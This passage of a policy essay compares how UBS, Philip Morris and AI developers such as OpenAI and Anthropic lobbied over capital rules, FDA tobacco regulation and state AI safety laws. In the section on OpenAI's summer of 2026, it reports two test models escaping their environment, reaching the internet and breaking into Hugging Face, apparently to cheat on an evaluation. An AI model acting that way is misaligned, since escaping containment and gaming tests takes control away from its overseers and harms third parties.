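| April 2026 | It sends parliament a bill with the 100 percent rule but softens other parts of the package |
| August 31, 2026 | An upper house committee prefers to let AT1 bonds cover half of the new requirement |
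| September 23, 2026 | The upper house votes 29 to 16 for 90 percent CET1 backing |
| November 24, 2026 | A lower house committee supports 90 percent by 13 votes to 12 |
| December 16, 2026 | The lower house is due to debate the bill |

The Swiss government's June 2025 package would have required UBS to hold up to $26 billion of extra core capital, about $3 billion of it for software and tax credits, according to Reuters' *Schweizer Parlamentssausschuss bremst bei UBS-Kapitalregeln*. The government could impose the $3 billion part by ordinance, without parliament. A parliamentary committee wanted to make the government wait and submit the whole package together, but the lower house rejected that in September 2025, according to AWP/SDA's *UBS-Aktie* (2025).

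UBS says it supports stronger regulation in principle but calls these measures "extreme." Its *Banking stability in Switzerland* blames Credit Suisse's failure on bad strategy, weak risk management and regulators who had exempted the bank from parts of the existing rules. UBS argues that Credit Suisse would have had to fix its problems years earlier if regulators had applied those rules. A parliamentary inquiry also criticized the exemptions, but they are also an argument for a simple rule that leaves regulators less room to grant them.

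UBS also criticized the upper house committee's AT1 plan at first, but within weeks its chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, called the plan the "way to go." This is hedging in Meckling's sense, because the government's plan would have cost UBS more.

Then the upper house debate ran over time, which delayed the vote by a week. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, had noticed that a group of lawmakers disliked both the government's plan and the AT1 plan but would accept 90 percent. She signaled that 90 percent was close to what she wanted, and it won, according to Bloomberg's *UBS Left Reeling as Swiss Finance Chief Wins Over Lawmakers*. UBS estimates that the 90 percent rule would require $16 billion of extra CET1 capital in its parent bank.

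The lower house committee backed 90 percent. It rejected 80 percent, which would have helped UBS, by a single vote, and the government's 100 percent by 17 to 7. If the full lower house agrees to 90 percent on December 16, parliament will have finished its work on the requirement. Otherwise the two houses will probably settle their differences in the spring of 2027, according to AWP's *Nationalratskommission bestätigt bei "Lex UBS" Eigenkapital von 90 Prozent*. Either way, opponents could force a referendum.

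### What UBS could afford

UBS made a profit of $7.8 billion in 2025 and another $5.8 billion in the first half of 2026. If it stopped paying dividends, it could build up the required $16 billion in about two years, and Swissinfo's *What the too-big-to-fail Swiss parliament vote means for UBS* concludes that it could meet the requirement. The government's proposed transition would give it much longer, until about 2035.

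UBS also starts with more capital than the 45 percent rule implies. Its backing was about 75 percent at the end of 2025, according to a government figure that a committee member quoted in Moneycab's *Kommission will fast so strenge UBS-Kapitalregeln wie der Bundesrat*. Bloomberg's *UBS Has Enough Capital to Meet Government Demands, SNB Says* reports that the Swiss National Bank said in mid-2026 that UBS already had enough capital to meet even the 100 percent rule.

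The lasting cost is the lower return on equity. If each dollar of equity costs UBS 7 cents a year more than the debt it replaces, the extra $16 billion would cost about $1.1 billion a year, or a seventh of its 2025 profit. That is a serious cost, and the claim is more believable because UBS has told its own investors much the same thing. UBS calculates that by the end of 2025, uncertainty over the rules had already made its shares lag behind those of American and European banks by 27 percent, or about 30 billion francs. Some of that gap may have other causes, such as absorbing Credit Suisse.

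How much stricter UBS's capital requirements would be than its competitors' depends on the measure. UBS says the full proposals would make its minimum requirement about 50 percent higher than those in the EU, Britain or the United States. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst estimated that UBS would need a CET1 ratio of 15.5 percent, about 15 percent higher than its peers' median of 13.5 percent. Keller-Sutter told the upper house that UBS's ratio would still be lower than Morgan Stanley's.

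UBS says the rule would force it to charge Swiss customers more for loans, while the government has argued that any price increases would happen abroad. UBS also rejects an economist's study that found low costs, arguing that investors do not lend more cheaply to a bank with more equity. If UBS is right, the rule would cost more than textbook theory predicts.

### Talk of moving the headquarters

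Much of the talk about UBS leaving Switzerland has come from outside the bank. In 2025 Cevian Capital, an activist investor in UBS, said the bank would have no realistic alternative to leaving if the government's capital proposals were adopted. That November the Financial Times reported that UBS's chairman, Colm Kelleher, had discussed a move to the United States with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Bloomberg reports that UBS has considered relocation among other options. Its *UBS Vows to Keep Fighting Swiss Capital Push After Vote Defeat* mentions a merger with a foreign bank as a possible response.

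UBS's public statements are milder, so it gets some benefit from the threat of leaving without making it. After the September vote it said only that it would "focus on protecting its long-term interests." Its finance chief, Todd Tuckner, has said that the bank wants to keep its headquarters in Switzerland, according to *UBS Aktie*, an article on the investor site AktienCheck.

Moving would be difficult. Another country would have to accept responsibility for a bank that Switzerland considers dangerously large, and its regulators would have their own demands. Shareholders would also have to approve. UBS's Swiss business would remain under Swiss supervision wherever the parent was, and wealthy clients who chose a Swiss bank because it was Swiss might leave. UBS would save perhaps $1 billion a year, on the rough figures above, and only once the rule applied in full. That is probably not enough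 to make UBS leave over the 90 percent rule, though a merger that made sense for other reasons could change the calculation.

The threat is also weaker than it would usually be coming from a country's third-largest private employer. Most governments fear losing a large employer, but the Swiss government is worried about having to rescue UBS, and it would have much less reason to worry if the parent bank moved to New York.

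UBS plans to explain in early February 2027 which options it is considering if the rules get stricter, according to *UBS Aktie vor dem Showdown am 16. Dezember*, another AktienCheck article. If the two houses of parliament still disagree by then, the announcement will come just before they settle the matter, when a threat would be most useful. A request for a foreign license or a shareholder vote would be stronger evidence that UBS is serious than a list of options would.

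### HSBC's review of 2015 and 2016

HSBC made a similar threat more openly in April 2015, when it announced that it was reviewing whether to keep its headquarters in London. The British government had raised its bank levy repeatedly since 2011. The levy applied to banks' worldwide balance sheets, so HSBC paid about $1.1 billion for 2014, more than any other bank, although it earned most of its profit in Asia.

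In July 2015 the chancellor, George Osborne, announced that he would cut the levy in stages and, from 2021, charge it only on banks' British business. He replaced much of the money with an 8 percent surcharge on bank profits in Britain. This helped HSBC and hurt smaller domestic lenders, some of which had paid no levy. In February 2016 HSBC's board voted unanimously to stay in Britain. It also stopped reconsidering the question every three years.

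HSBC's threat to leave was more believable than UBS's. The bank had been based in Hong Kong until the early 1990s and still had a large business there, but it stayed. Osborne may have had other reasons to change the levy, and HSBC never said that the change was decisive. But a bank in HSBC's position had little to lose by announcing a review. The same is true of companies outside banking, such as OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in 2023 that it might leave the EU.

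Osborne could satisfy HSBC by changing a tax, at some cost to other banks. Keller-Sutter has less to offer, because UBS wants to avoid holding the capital that she is seeking as protection.

### Why lobbying worked better in Washington than in Bern

UBS won some relief, though far less than US banks did. The extra capital required fell from as much as $26 billion in the June 2025 plan to $16 billion under the 90 percent rule, although part of the drop reflects changes in the estimates.

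Switzerland and the United States had both just lived through a banking disaster. Three of the five largest bank failures in US history happened in the spring of 2023, and regulators proposed the endgame plan only a few months later. A recent collapse was therefore not enough to overcome the banks' opposition, so it cannot by itself explain the Swiss outcome.

It may matter more whether the rule addresses what caused the collapse. The American banks that failed were mid-sized lenders with bond losses and nervous depositors, but most of the new capital would have come from the largest banks, such as JPMorgan Chase, which had just rescued one of the failed lenders. JPMorgan could reasonably object that it had done nothing wrong. In Switzerland, the central bank said that Credit Suisse had failed partly because of the weakness that the bill addresses, and UBS had inherited Credit Suisse's foreign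 business.

The change of government explains part of the American result. Without Trump's election, Bowman would not have had Barr's job, and the largest banks would probably have faced an increase. But about half of the swing came before the election, when the proposed increase fell from 19 percent to 9. Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) attributes the 2023 plan's failure to opposition from Congress, the banks and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors. New appointments don't explain the whole change either, since Jerome Powell, Jefferson and Lisa Cook voted to seek comment on both the 2023 increase and the 2026 cut.

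Switzerland had no such change. Keller-Sutter has been finance minister since before Credit Suisse failed. She belongs to a pro-business party, but her main support on this bill came from the left. That support gave her a majority, so UBS's usual allies could not block the bill.

The number of banks affected also mattered, but in the opposite direction from what Stigler's theory might suggest. A single firm with billions at stake should lobby very effectively, since it does not have to share the benefits or persuade others to help pay. UBS lobbied hard and reasonably objected that Switzerland "should not enact laws that are tailored to a single company," but being the only target was also its political weakness. The American plan covered dozens of banks with customers in every state, and it also annoyed home buyers' advocates and solar developers. Business groups and some cantons supported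 UBS, but few Swiss voters could see what the rule would cost them, and they could easily understand Keller-Sutter's question of whether shareholders or taxpayers should bear the risks that a big bank takes abroad.

The banks also faced different decision-makers. In the United States, appointed regulators wrote the rule and had to worry that a court would strike it down, so the threat of a lawsuit gave banks considerable leverage before anyone filed one. In Switzerland, parliament is writing the main rule, and voters may make the final decision. The Social Democrats have threatened a referendum if parliament weakens the bill too much, so even lawmakers who sympathize with UBS have a reason not to give it everything it wants.

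None of these factors made the Swiss result inevitable. UBS seemed to be winning until a debate ran late, and one more vote in committee in November could have changed the recommendation to 80 percent.

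## Cigarettes: Philip Morris's support for federal regulation

Outsiders know much more about what Philip Morris's managers would privately tolerate than about what UBS's would, because lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to publish millions of pages of internal papers. Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette maker, fought regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the 1990s, then campaigned for it from 2000, while its main rivals stayed opposed. Its papers from those years record which rules it wanted and which it meant to stop. The company endorsed the law Congress passed in 2009, even though the law did not meet several of its conditions.

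### From lawsuit to lobbying

In August 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes by treating nicotine as a drug and tobacco products as medical devices. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency this power. Soon afterward, Philip Morris began telling the public that it wanted regulation.

Philip Morris managers had considered supporting regulation for years. PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing*, a hostile account, quotes a 1995 company report that called some restriction inevitable and concluded that "it's better to shape the agenda than to stand pat and fight." In 1997 the big tobacco companies agreed to limited FDA authority as part of a proposed legal settlement, but Congress did not approve it. In 1998 they settled with 46 states for $206 billion over 25 years.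 *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* attributes Philip Morris's change of tactics to these legal losses and its collapsing public image.

The timing of Philip Morris's support is odd if the company was only hedging against regulation it expected, because the Supreme Court had just removed the immediate threat. But the ruling may have made regulation more attractive, since only Congress could now give the FDA power over cigarettes, and Philip Morris could bargain with Congress over the wording. Members introduced at least eight bills to grant that power in 2000 and 2001. The company thought that the Republicans who then controlled Congress would write a milder law than a future Democratic majority would.

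### What the company wanted

The main study of the company's papers is McDaniel and Malone's *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005). They searched the company's files for documents dated from October 1998 to December 2004, starting with terms such as "FDA" and "regulatory strategy" and adding names and phrases as they found them. They retrieved more than 18,000 documents and used the roughly 3,000 relevant ones to reconstruct the order of events. Most of the relevant documents date from 2000 and 2001. The archive held only 115 Philip Morris documents from 2003 and none from 2004, so the study is much better on the start of the campaign than on the later bargaining. The staff who wrote the memos also knew that outsiders might one day read them, although some were indiscreet anyway.

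Philip Morris said publicly that it wanted predictable rules. It had tested its explanations on 12 focus groups, whose members found business reasons more believable than moral ones. Predictability may still have been a real aim, but in March 2001 Steve Parrish, the head of corporate affairs, presented regulation to the board as part of a plan to make Philip Morris a normal, legitimate company again. A company poll that month found that 50 percent of adults had an unfavorable view of Philip Morris, but only 35 percent did once they knew it supported FDA regulation.

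Legitimacy could also help in court. When the Justice Department sued the industry for racketeering, Philip Morris cited its support for regulation as proof that it had changed. McDaniel and Malone add that a better reputation might make jurors more sympathetic.

Philip Morris tried to hide how closely it was working with Congress. In June 2001 Parrish told the Washington Post that the company had "significant problems" with a House bill by Tom Davis and did not support it. Yet the company's public relations firm appears to have prepared talking points, a letter to colleagues and a newspaper article for Davis to use. An executive at the firm wrote "I would still not concede the obvious" in an email rebuking a company lawyer, who had admitted to a trade publication that Philip Morris preferred Davis's bill and a similar one by Senator Bill Frist.

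Philip Morris publicly called its rivals obstructionists for opposing these bills but privately welcomed their opposition. One of its lawyers told a member of Congress that the rivals' opposition would keep people from seeing the effort as "pro-tobacco."

### Its terms and the 2009 Act

Philip Morris's law firm, Arnold & Porter, drafted model legislation, as Anthropic has since done for frontier AI. In March 2001 Philip Morris published a white paper with many of its conditions for supporting regulation, and internal memos contain others. The table compares these conditions with the *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act*, which Congress passed in 2009.

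| Subject | Philip Morris's position, 2000–2001 | The 2009 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Banning cigarettes | Unacceptable | The FDA may not ban them or require a prescription |
| Nicotine | Some limits acceptable, elimination unacceptable | The FDA may lower it, but not to zero |
| Other harmful substances | Removal acceptable if the taste stays much the same | The FDA may order removal, but must consider technical feasibility and smuggling |
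| Warnings | Text only, on 25 percent of the pack | Pictures and text on half of the front and back |
| Words such as "light" | Companies keep using them | Companies need FDA approval to use them |
| Marketing | Limits on advertising that children see, none on advertising mainly for adults | The FDA's 1996 youth rules take effect, and it may add any limits the Constitution allows |
| Claims of lower risk | The test is the benefit to individual smokers | The test is the effect on everybody, including nonsmokers |
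| State law | A 1965 law keeps overriding state rules on warnings and advertising | States may restrict advertising but not set product standards |

The Act also made the companies submit new products for review and pay fees to fund the FDA's work on tobacco. Cigarettes on sale by February 15, 2007, could stay on the market. To sell a newer one, a company usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to an older product. The Act banned fruit and candy flavors at once but left the decision on menthol to the FDA.

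The bill met Philip Morris's terms on bans and on eliminating nicotine, but not on warnings, "light" cigarettes or the test for lower-risk claims. Its parent company, by then called Altria, still endorsed the bill, although Altria's chief executive, Michael Szymanczyk, objected that parts of it might violate free speech. So some of the company's refusals in 2001 were bargaining positions. Internal papers are better evidence of a firm's limits than press releases, but they also record what the firm hopes to get.

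McDaniel and Malone suspected that Philip Morris's support for stricter rules was a bluff. In 2004 the company had backed a bill by Senators Edward Kennedy and Mike DeWine that went well beyond the Davis and Frist bills. The Senate passed it, but negotiators from the two houses dropped the FDA provisions, and McDaniel and Malone thought Philip Morris probably knew they would. Their suspicion was reasonable in 2005 but looks weaker now, because the company also endorsed the 2009 bill, which was very likely to pass.

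The public list of conditions in Philip Morris's white paper did not include its firmest and perhaps most important one, that Congress keep the part of the 1965 law that courts had interpreted as blocking some kinds of lawsuit by smokers. When John Scruggs, the company's chief lobbyist, learned in early 2000 that Frist's staff were planning to repeal that part, he told them that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill any bill that did so. The 2009 Act let states limit cigarette advertising again but kept the protection against lawsuits.

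### Whether the Act protected Marlboro

Some critics called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act," after Philip Morris's main brand. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, argue that even a perfect law would have helped the company, because regulation tends to preserve the existing market, which Philip Morris led. On this view, Philip Morris was raising its rivals' costs by supporting limits on the advertising they needed to win over Marlboro smokers, and a review of new brands that Marlboro itself could skip.

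The companies' later conduct fits this view fairly well. In August 2011 R.J. Reynolds, Lorillard and two smaller companies sued to stop the picture warnings. Altria did not join them, but it benefited when the courts blocked the warnings. The FDA later tried again. CBS News reported in January 2025 that the agency's commissioner, Robert Califf, complained that companies were still "fighting us tooth and nail" over warnings.

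But advertising limits can also hurt a market leader. Congress noted in the Act that over 80 percent of young smokers chose one of three heavily advertised brands, compared with 54 percent of smokers aged 26 and older. Marlboro was one of the three, so advertising was probably bringing Philip Morris new customers. The papers also provide little direct evidence that Philip Morris wanted the law to protect its market share. In McDaniel and Malone's account, managers worried mostly about reputation and lawsuits.

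Philip Morris sold about half of all American cigarettes in 2009 and still sold more than 40 percent in the mid-2020s, most of them Marlboros. This is roughly consistent with the law having frozen market shares, but cigarette brands are hard to displace even without such a law. New competition came mainly from e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches. The FDA's 2025 survey of middle and high school students found that 5.2 percent had used e-cigarettes in the past month, 1.7 percent had used pouches and 1.4 percent had smoked cigarettes, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA* (2026).

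### Whether health groups should have accepted it

The bill divided people trying to reduce smoking. PR Watch quotes the political scientist Michael Givel as saying that the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, began secret talks with Philip Morris in November 2001. The main cancer, heart and lung charities joined the campaign in supporting the 2004 bill. Givel (2005) reports that supporters said the bill would "protect kids and save lives" by letting the FDA restrict advertising and make cigarettes less harmful. They also believed Congress would never give the FDA this authority without a compromise with the industry.

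Michael Siegel, a tobacco researcher, predicted in his blog post *New Research Suggests FDA Tobacco Regulation Would Be Enormous Victory* (2005) that smokers would see FDA regulation as a stamp of approval, that states would stop paying for anti-smoking programs, and that juries would no longer punish companies that obeyed a federal regulator. Philip Morris's own polling supported his first prediction, with 63 percent of Americans agreeing that FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe. In a statement from UCSF (2005), Malone warned against any bill that was "palatable to the world's largest tobacco company."

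The history of tobacco regulation supported Glantz and colleagues. The 1965 law put warnings on cigarette packs, but for 44 years it also stopped states from restricting cigarette advertising, and it let companies argue in court that they had warned their customers. In 1970 health advocates helped get cigarette advertisements off television and radio. Broadcasters then no longer had to run free anti-smoking messages in reply, which had been reducing smoking more than the advertisements had been increasing it. Advocates did better when they refused to compromise over smoking on airliners, which Congress banned in stages from 1988 despite the industry's opposition.

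The 2009 Act turned out better than Siegel feared. It barred companies from telling consumers that the FDA endorsed their products, and it did not affect pending lawsuits. Smokers have continued to win damages. The health groups also got much more than Philip Morris had offered in 2001, so their holding out against the Davis and Frist bills was worthwhile.

The bill's supporters might have got even more. Glantz and colleagues point out that the two sides settled the basic terms when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power, and that supporters did not reopen them after Democrats won the 2008 election. The Senate passed the bill by 79 votes to 17 and the House by 307 to 97, so its sponsors could have lost dozens of votes over stricter terms and still won. But some of those votes may have depended on Altria's endorsement, and nobody knows how many the bill would have lost if the company had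 opposed it.

### How much the law reduced smoking

About a fifth of American adults smoked in 2009, and about a tenth did in 2024. The Act contributed to this decline, but probably only modestly. Smoking had already been falling for decades, the federal cigarette tax more than doubled in 2009, and many smokers have since switched to e-cigarettes. Its flavor ban and limits on marketing to children may have helped keep teenagers from starting.

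The FDA's strongest power under the Act is to change what is in a cigarette, but this power cannot have contributed much because the agency has hardly used it. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids describes three proposed standards for tobacco ingredients, one from 2017 and two from 2022, none of which the FDA has put into effect. One of the 2022 proposals would have banned menthol cigarettes, and the Trump administration withdrew it in 2025. Philip Morris and its rivals have therefore never faced the part of the law that could hurt them most.

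### The nicotine cap

The FDA came closest to using that power in January 2025, a few days before President Biden left office. It proposed limiting nicotine to 0.70 milligrams per gram of tobacco so that cigarettes would no longer be very addictive. Ordinary cigarettes contain more than 20 times as much. The agency had announced a similar plan in 2017, during Trump's first term, but dropped it from its agenda in November 2019, as Fortune (2019) reported.

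Philip Morris had told congressional staff in 2001 that it could accept nicotine limits as long as they did not "severely limit choice" for smokers who dislike weak cigarettes. The 2025 cap would have taken every ordinary cigarette off the market. The company opposed it, as its earlier position implied, and this time its rivals did too. Bloomberg Government's *Tobacco Industry Fights Biden's Proposed Cigarette Nicotine Cut* (2025) reports that an Altria subsidiary called the cap a "bad idea" and said the FDA lacked the analytical methods to support it. The manufacturer ITG Brands said companies would need at least eight to twelve years to comply, while the FDA had proposed two.

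ITG had an obvious reason to give a high figure. A small company, 22nd Century, has already sold cigarettes with about 95 percent less nicotine, so the product is possible. But converting the whole industry's tobacco supply would be much harder, and two years may well have been too short.

The companies also argued that the cap was illegal, because 0.70 milligrams is zero in practice and the 2009 Act forbids a reduction to zero. Mitch Zeller, who ran the FDA's tobacco center in Trump's first term, replied that the law allows any reduction short of zero. The Act's wording supports him. But Lynn Kozlowski, a public health professor, expected "a lot of legal fights about what zero means" if a cigarette no longer had enough nicotine to satisfy a smoker. Glantz and colleagues had treated the ban on zero nicotine as one of the Act's less harmful compromises. Sixteen years later, the ban gave the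 companies grounds for a lawsuit that could delay a cap for years.

They have not needed to sue. The September 2025 edition of the *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) from HHS, the department that oversees the FDA, lists the nicotine rule as withdrawn on April 21, 2025. A later administration could revive it, since the plan has already come back once.

In 2026 the FDA instead loosened its rules with guidance that lets companies sell some e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches while their applications are pending, without risking enforcement. Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice (2026) report in *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* that this could bring hundreds more products to market. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which had negotiated with Philip Morris to get the Act passed, called the guidance "a gift to Big Tobacco" in *New FDA Guidance Gives the Tobacco Industry a Free Pass* (2026). In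 September the FDA announced that it was also reconsidering its review process, which a company had challenged in a Texas court.

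## State AI laws: how developers moved from opposition to support

Philip Morris sued to block federal regulation in 1996 and was campaigning for it four years later. OpenAI made a similar turn on state AI laws within two years. It opposed a California safety bill in August 2024, and in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the milder law passed in its place. Anthropic was less hostile from the start and has gone further. In October 2026 it asked for courts to have the power to halt a dangerous model. Outsiders have not seen the companies' internal memos on these laws, so they must infer motives from which clauses each company accepted or fought, and when.

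| Measure | Fate | Outside check on developers | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Yearly audit | Opposed | Qualified support after amendments |
| California SB 53 | Signed, September 2025 | None | Supported after signing | Supported before the final vote |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | None | Wanted it to match California's law | Supported |
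| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, July 2026 | Yearly audit | Supported | Supported |
| Massachusetts proposal | Under consideration in September 2026 | Risk evaluation every four months | Supported audits, split from Anthropic over the proposal | Supported |

### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. The attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules, and a company that failed to take reasonable care could have been liable for a catastrophe its model helped cause.

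OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The warning was weak because the bill covered any developer doing business in the state. A company that moved its head office to Texas would still have had to comply unless it gave up its Californian customers, which would have cost far more than writing a safety protocol. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it.

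In July 2024, Anthropic told lawmakers it would support California's SB 1047 if they amended it. It asked them to drop a proposed new agency for frontier models and to let the state act before harm occurred only in a few cases, such as an imminent catastrophe or a company lying about its safety plan. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, accepted much of this in August. The amended bill had no new agency, and the attorney general could seek penalties only once harm had happened or was imminent.

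Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that "we are not certain of this," according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), disliked some of the changes Anthropic had obtained but preferred its approach to that of OpenAI, which they accused of choosing to "fearmonger and offer excuses."

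Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it could give the public "a false sense of security" about a fast-moving technology (quoted in Digital Trends).

### SB 53

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener used their report to write a second bill, SB 53. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts most of the duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and regularly tell the state about risks from models they use internally.

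Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The law firm O'Melveny says the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in that group.

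SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no audits and no new liability for catastrophes. An earlier version included audits and a lower revenue threshold, but lawmakers cut both before the final vote. The committee called the approach "very light-touch." A developer has to follow its own framework but largely decides what goes into it. This makes it easy to comply with the wording of SB 53 without serving its purpose, though a careless promise can still get a developer into legal trouble. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in breach of its own safety commitments. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

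Even this bill met opposition. The Los Angeles Times column *Tech bros hate this college student* (2025) said the industry had lobbied "full force" and watered it down somewhat. In *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, Albergotti (2025) explained that companies opposed such a modest bill because they saw it as the start of a slippery slope.

In August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant with the state's requirements if it had signed either the European Union's code of practice for general AI models or a safety agreement with a US federal agency (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had just said it would sign the European code and had already committed to federal testing, so it would have qualified without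 any further work. The European code includes real duties, some of them close to California's, but under Lehane's wording a developer could have qualified with only a federal testing agreement, which is voluntary.

Lehane also asked the state to exempt small developers and warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 law that has held up housing in the courts for decades. SB 53 gave OpenAI only a small part of what it wanted, by letting developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule if the state decides the rule is equivalent. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that worked on the bill, later told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had tried to weaken it.

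Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8 and was the only major developer to do so before the bill passed. It said it would have preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for them. It also said that it and its main competitors already published much of what the bill required. Anthropic argued that without the law, developers might cut back or drop their safety and disclosure programs to compete as their models became more powerful. Newsom signed the bill three weeks after the endorsement.

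### New York, Illinois and Massachusetts

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. According to *The State AI Law War* (Tokmakov, 2026), OpenAI pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to match California's law instead of exceeding it. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, had also criticized the original bill, though the company later backed the law.

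Hochul signed the act in December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan write in *The new frontier* that it brought New York "neatly into alignment with California." It removed the ban on risky releases and lowered the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

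In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded a frontier developer from lawsuits over a catastrophe if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. A 1957 law gave nuclear companies comparable protection but also set aside money for victims.

Three months later Illinois adopted a different bill, SB 315, with the support of both companies. From January 2028 developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to hire an independent auditor every year to check their safety plans. They must report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if the risk is imminent, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's lawmakers had cut an audit requirement from SB 53 ten months earlier, while trying to satisfy opponents.

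A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would go further by requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the catastrophic risks of their models. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic was at odds with the other big technology companies over the proposal. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state and local policy, said "we don't believe" transparency and self-reporting "are sufficient anymore," according to a Politico report quoted by Tokmakov.

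OpenAI says it supports independent audits in Massachusetts. The disagreement is probably over what outside reviewers examine. An auditor in Illinois will check whether a company has followed its own plan, so a company with a weak plan and good records can pass. An evaluator in Massachusetts would examine whether the model itself is dangerous, and might conclude that it is. OpenAI prefers to have federal experts do that work because they have access to classified information and more technical staff. The argument is reasonable but also convenient for OpenAI as long as no federal law requires such evaluations.

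### OpenAI's summer of 2026

On July 15, nine days after Illinois adopted its audit requirement, OpenAI set out its strategy. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called it "reverse federalism." States would pass matching laws on published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits until the laws amounted to a national standard, which Congress could adopt. Lehane argued that anything more risked "policy creep" and that states should not "conduct highly technical reviews." By Tokmakov's account, Anthropic's strategy is nearly the opposite, since it wants each state to demand more than the last.

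Later that month OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that two models it was testing had escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were apparently looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that the law requires reports only on incidents involving deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe.

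On August 21 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to improve their own security throughout development and monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the request as the first of its kind from a major developer. The monitoring duty would cover harm to outsiders but not an agent that misbehaved only on its developer's own computers. The legislature was in the last days of its session, so a quick change was unlikely.

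On September 9 OpenAI endorsed four California bills. Two mainly regulate AI assessors and auditors. SB 813 sets up a process for approving independent organizations that assess AI risks, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with rules on their independence. The other two concern children's use of chatbots (SB 1119) and companies that make DNA to order (AB 1864). *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills before, and said OpenAI had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities."

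All four bills had already passed the legislature. OpenAI announced its support at about the same time as Newsom's office announced that he had signed the bill on independent auditors, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Lehane also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, but did not mention that its support began after Newsom signed it. Calvin had already called a similar line in the August request "a little funny."

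### What each company offered Newsom in October

On September 18 Newsom signed executive order N-9-26, which told his agencies to recommend stronger rules by mid-November. He wanted advice on outside evaluators, a wider duty to report incidents, and a way to shut down models in an emergency, which SB 1047 would have required two years earlier. Anthropic sent its suggestions on October 15 and OpenAI on October 20. The fullest comparison of the two proposals is in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

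| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a dangerous model | A court, if the attorney general asks | The developer, which must build shutdown mechanisms and use them |
| How much to shut down | One agent or one customer's access first, the whole model only in extreme cases | Whatever fits the case, such as a training run, an agent's network access or a service |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators with access to the most capable models and internal information | A yearly audit of compliance, and technical assessments when serious risks appear |
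| Incident reports | More kinds of incident, including models that get around safeguards | The same |

Under Anthropic's proposal, a court order could stop a developer from releasing a model, using it internally or working on it further. The attorney general would need evidence of an imminent risk of catastrophic harm. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* that OpenAI's letter did not support such orders.

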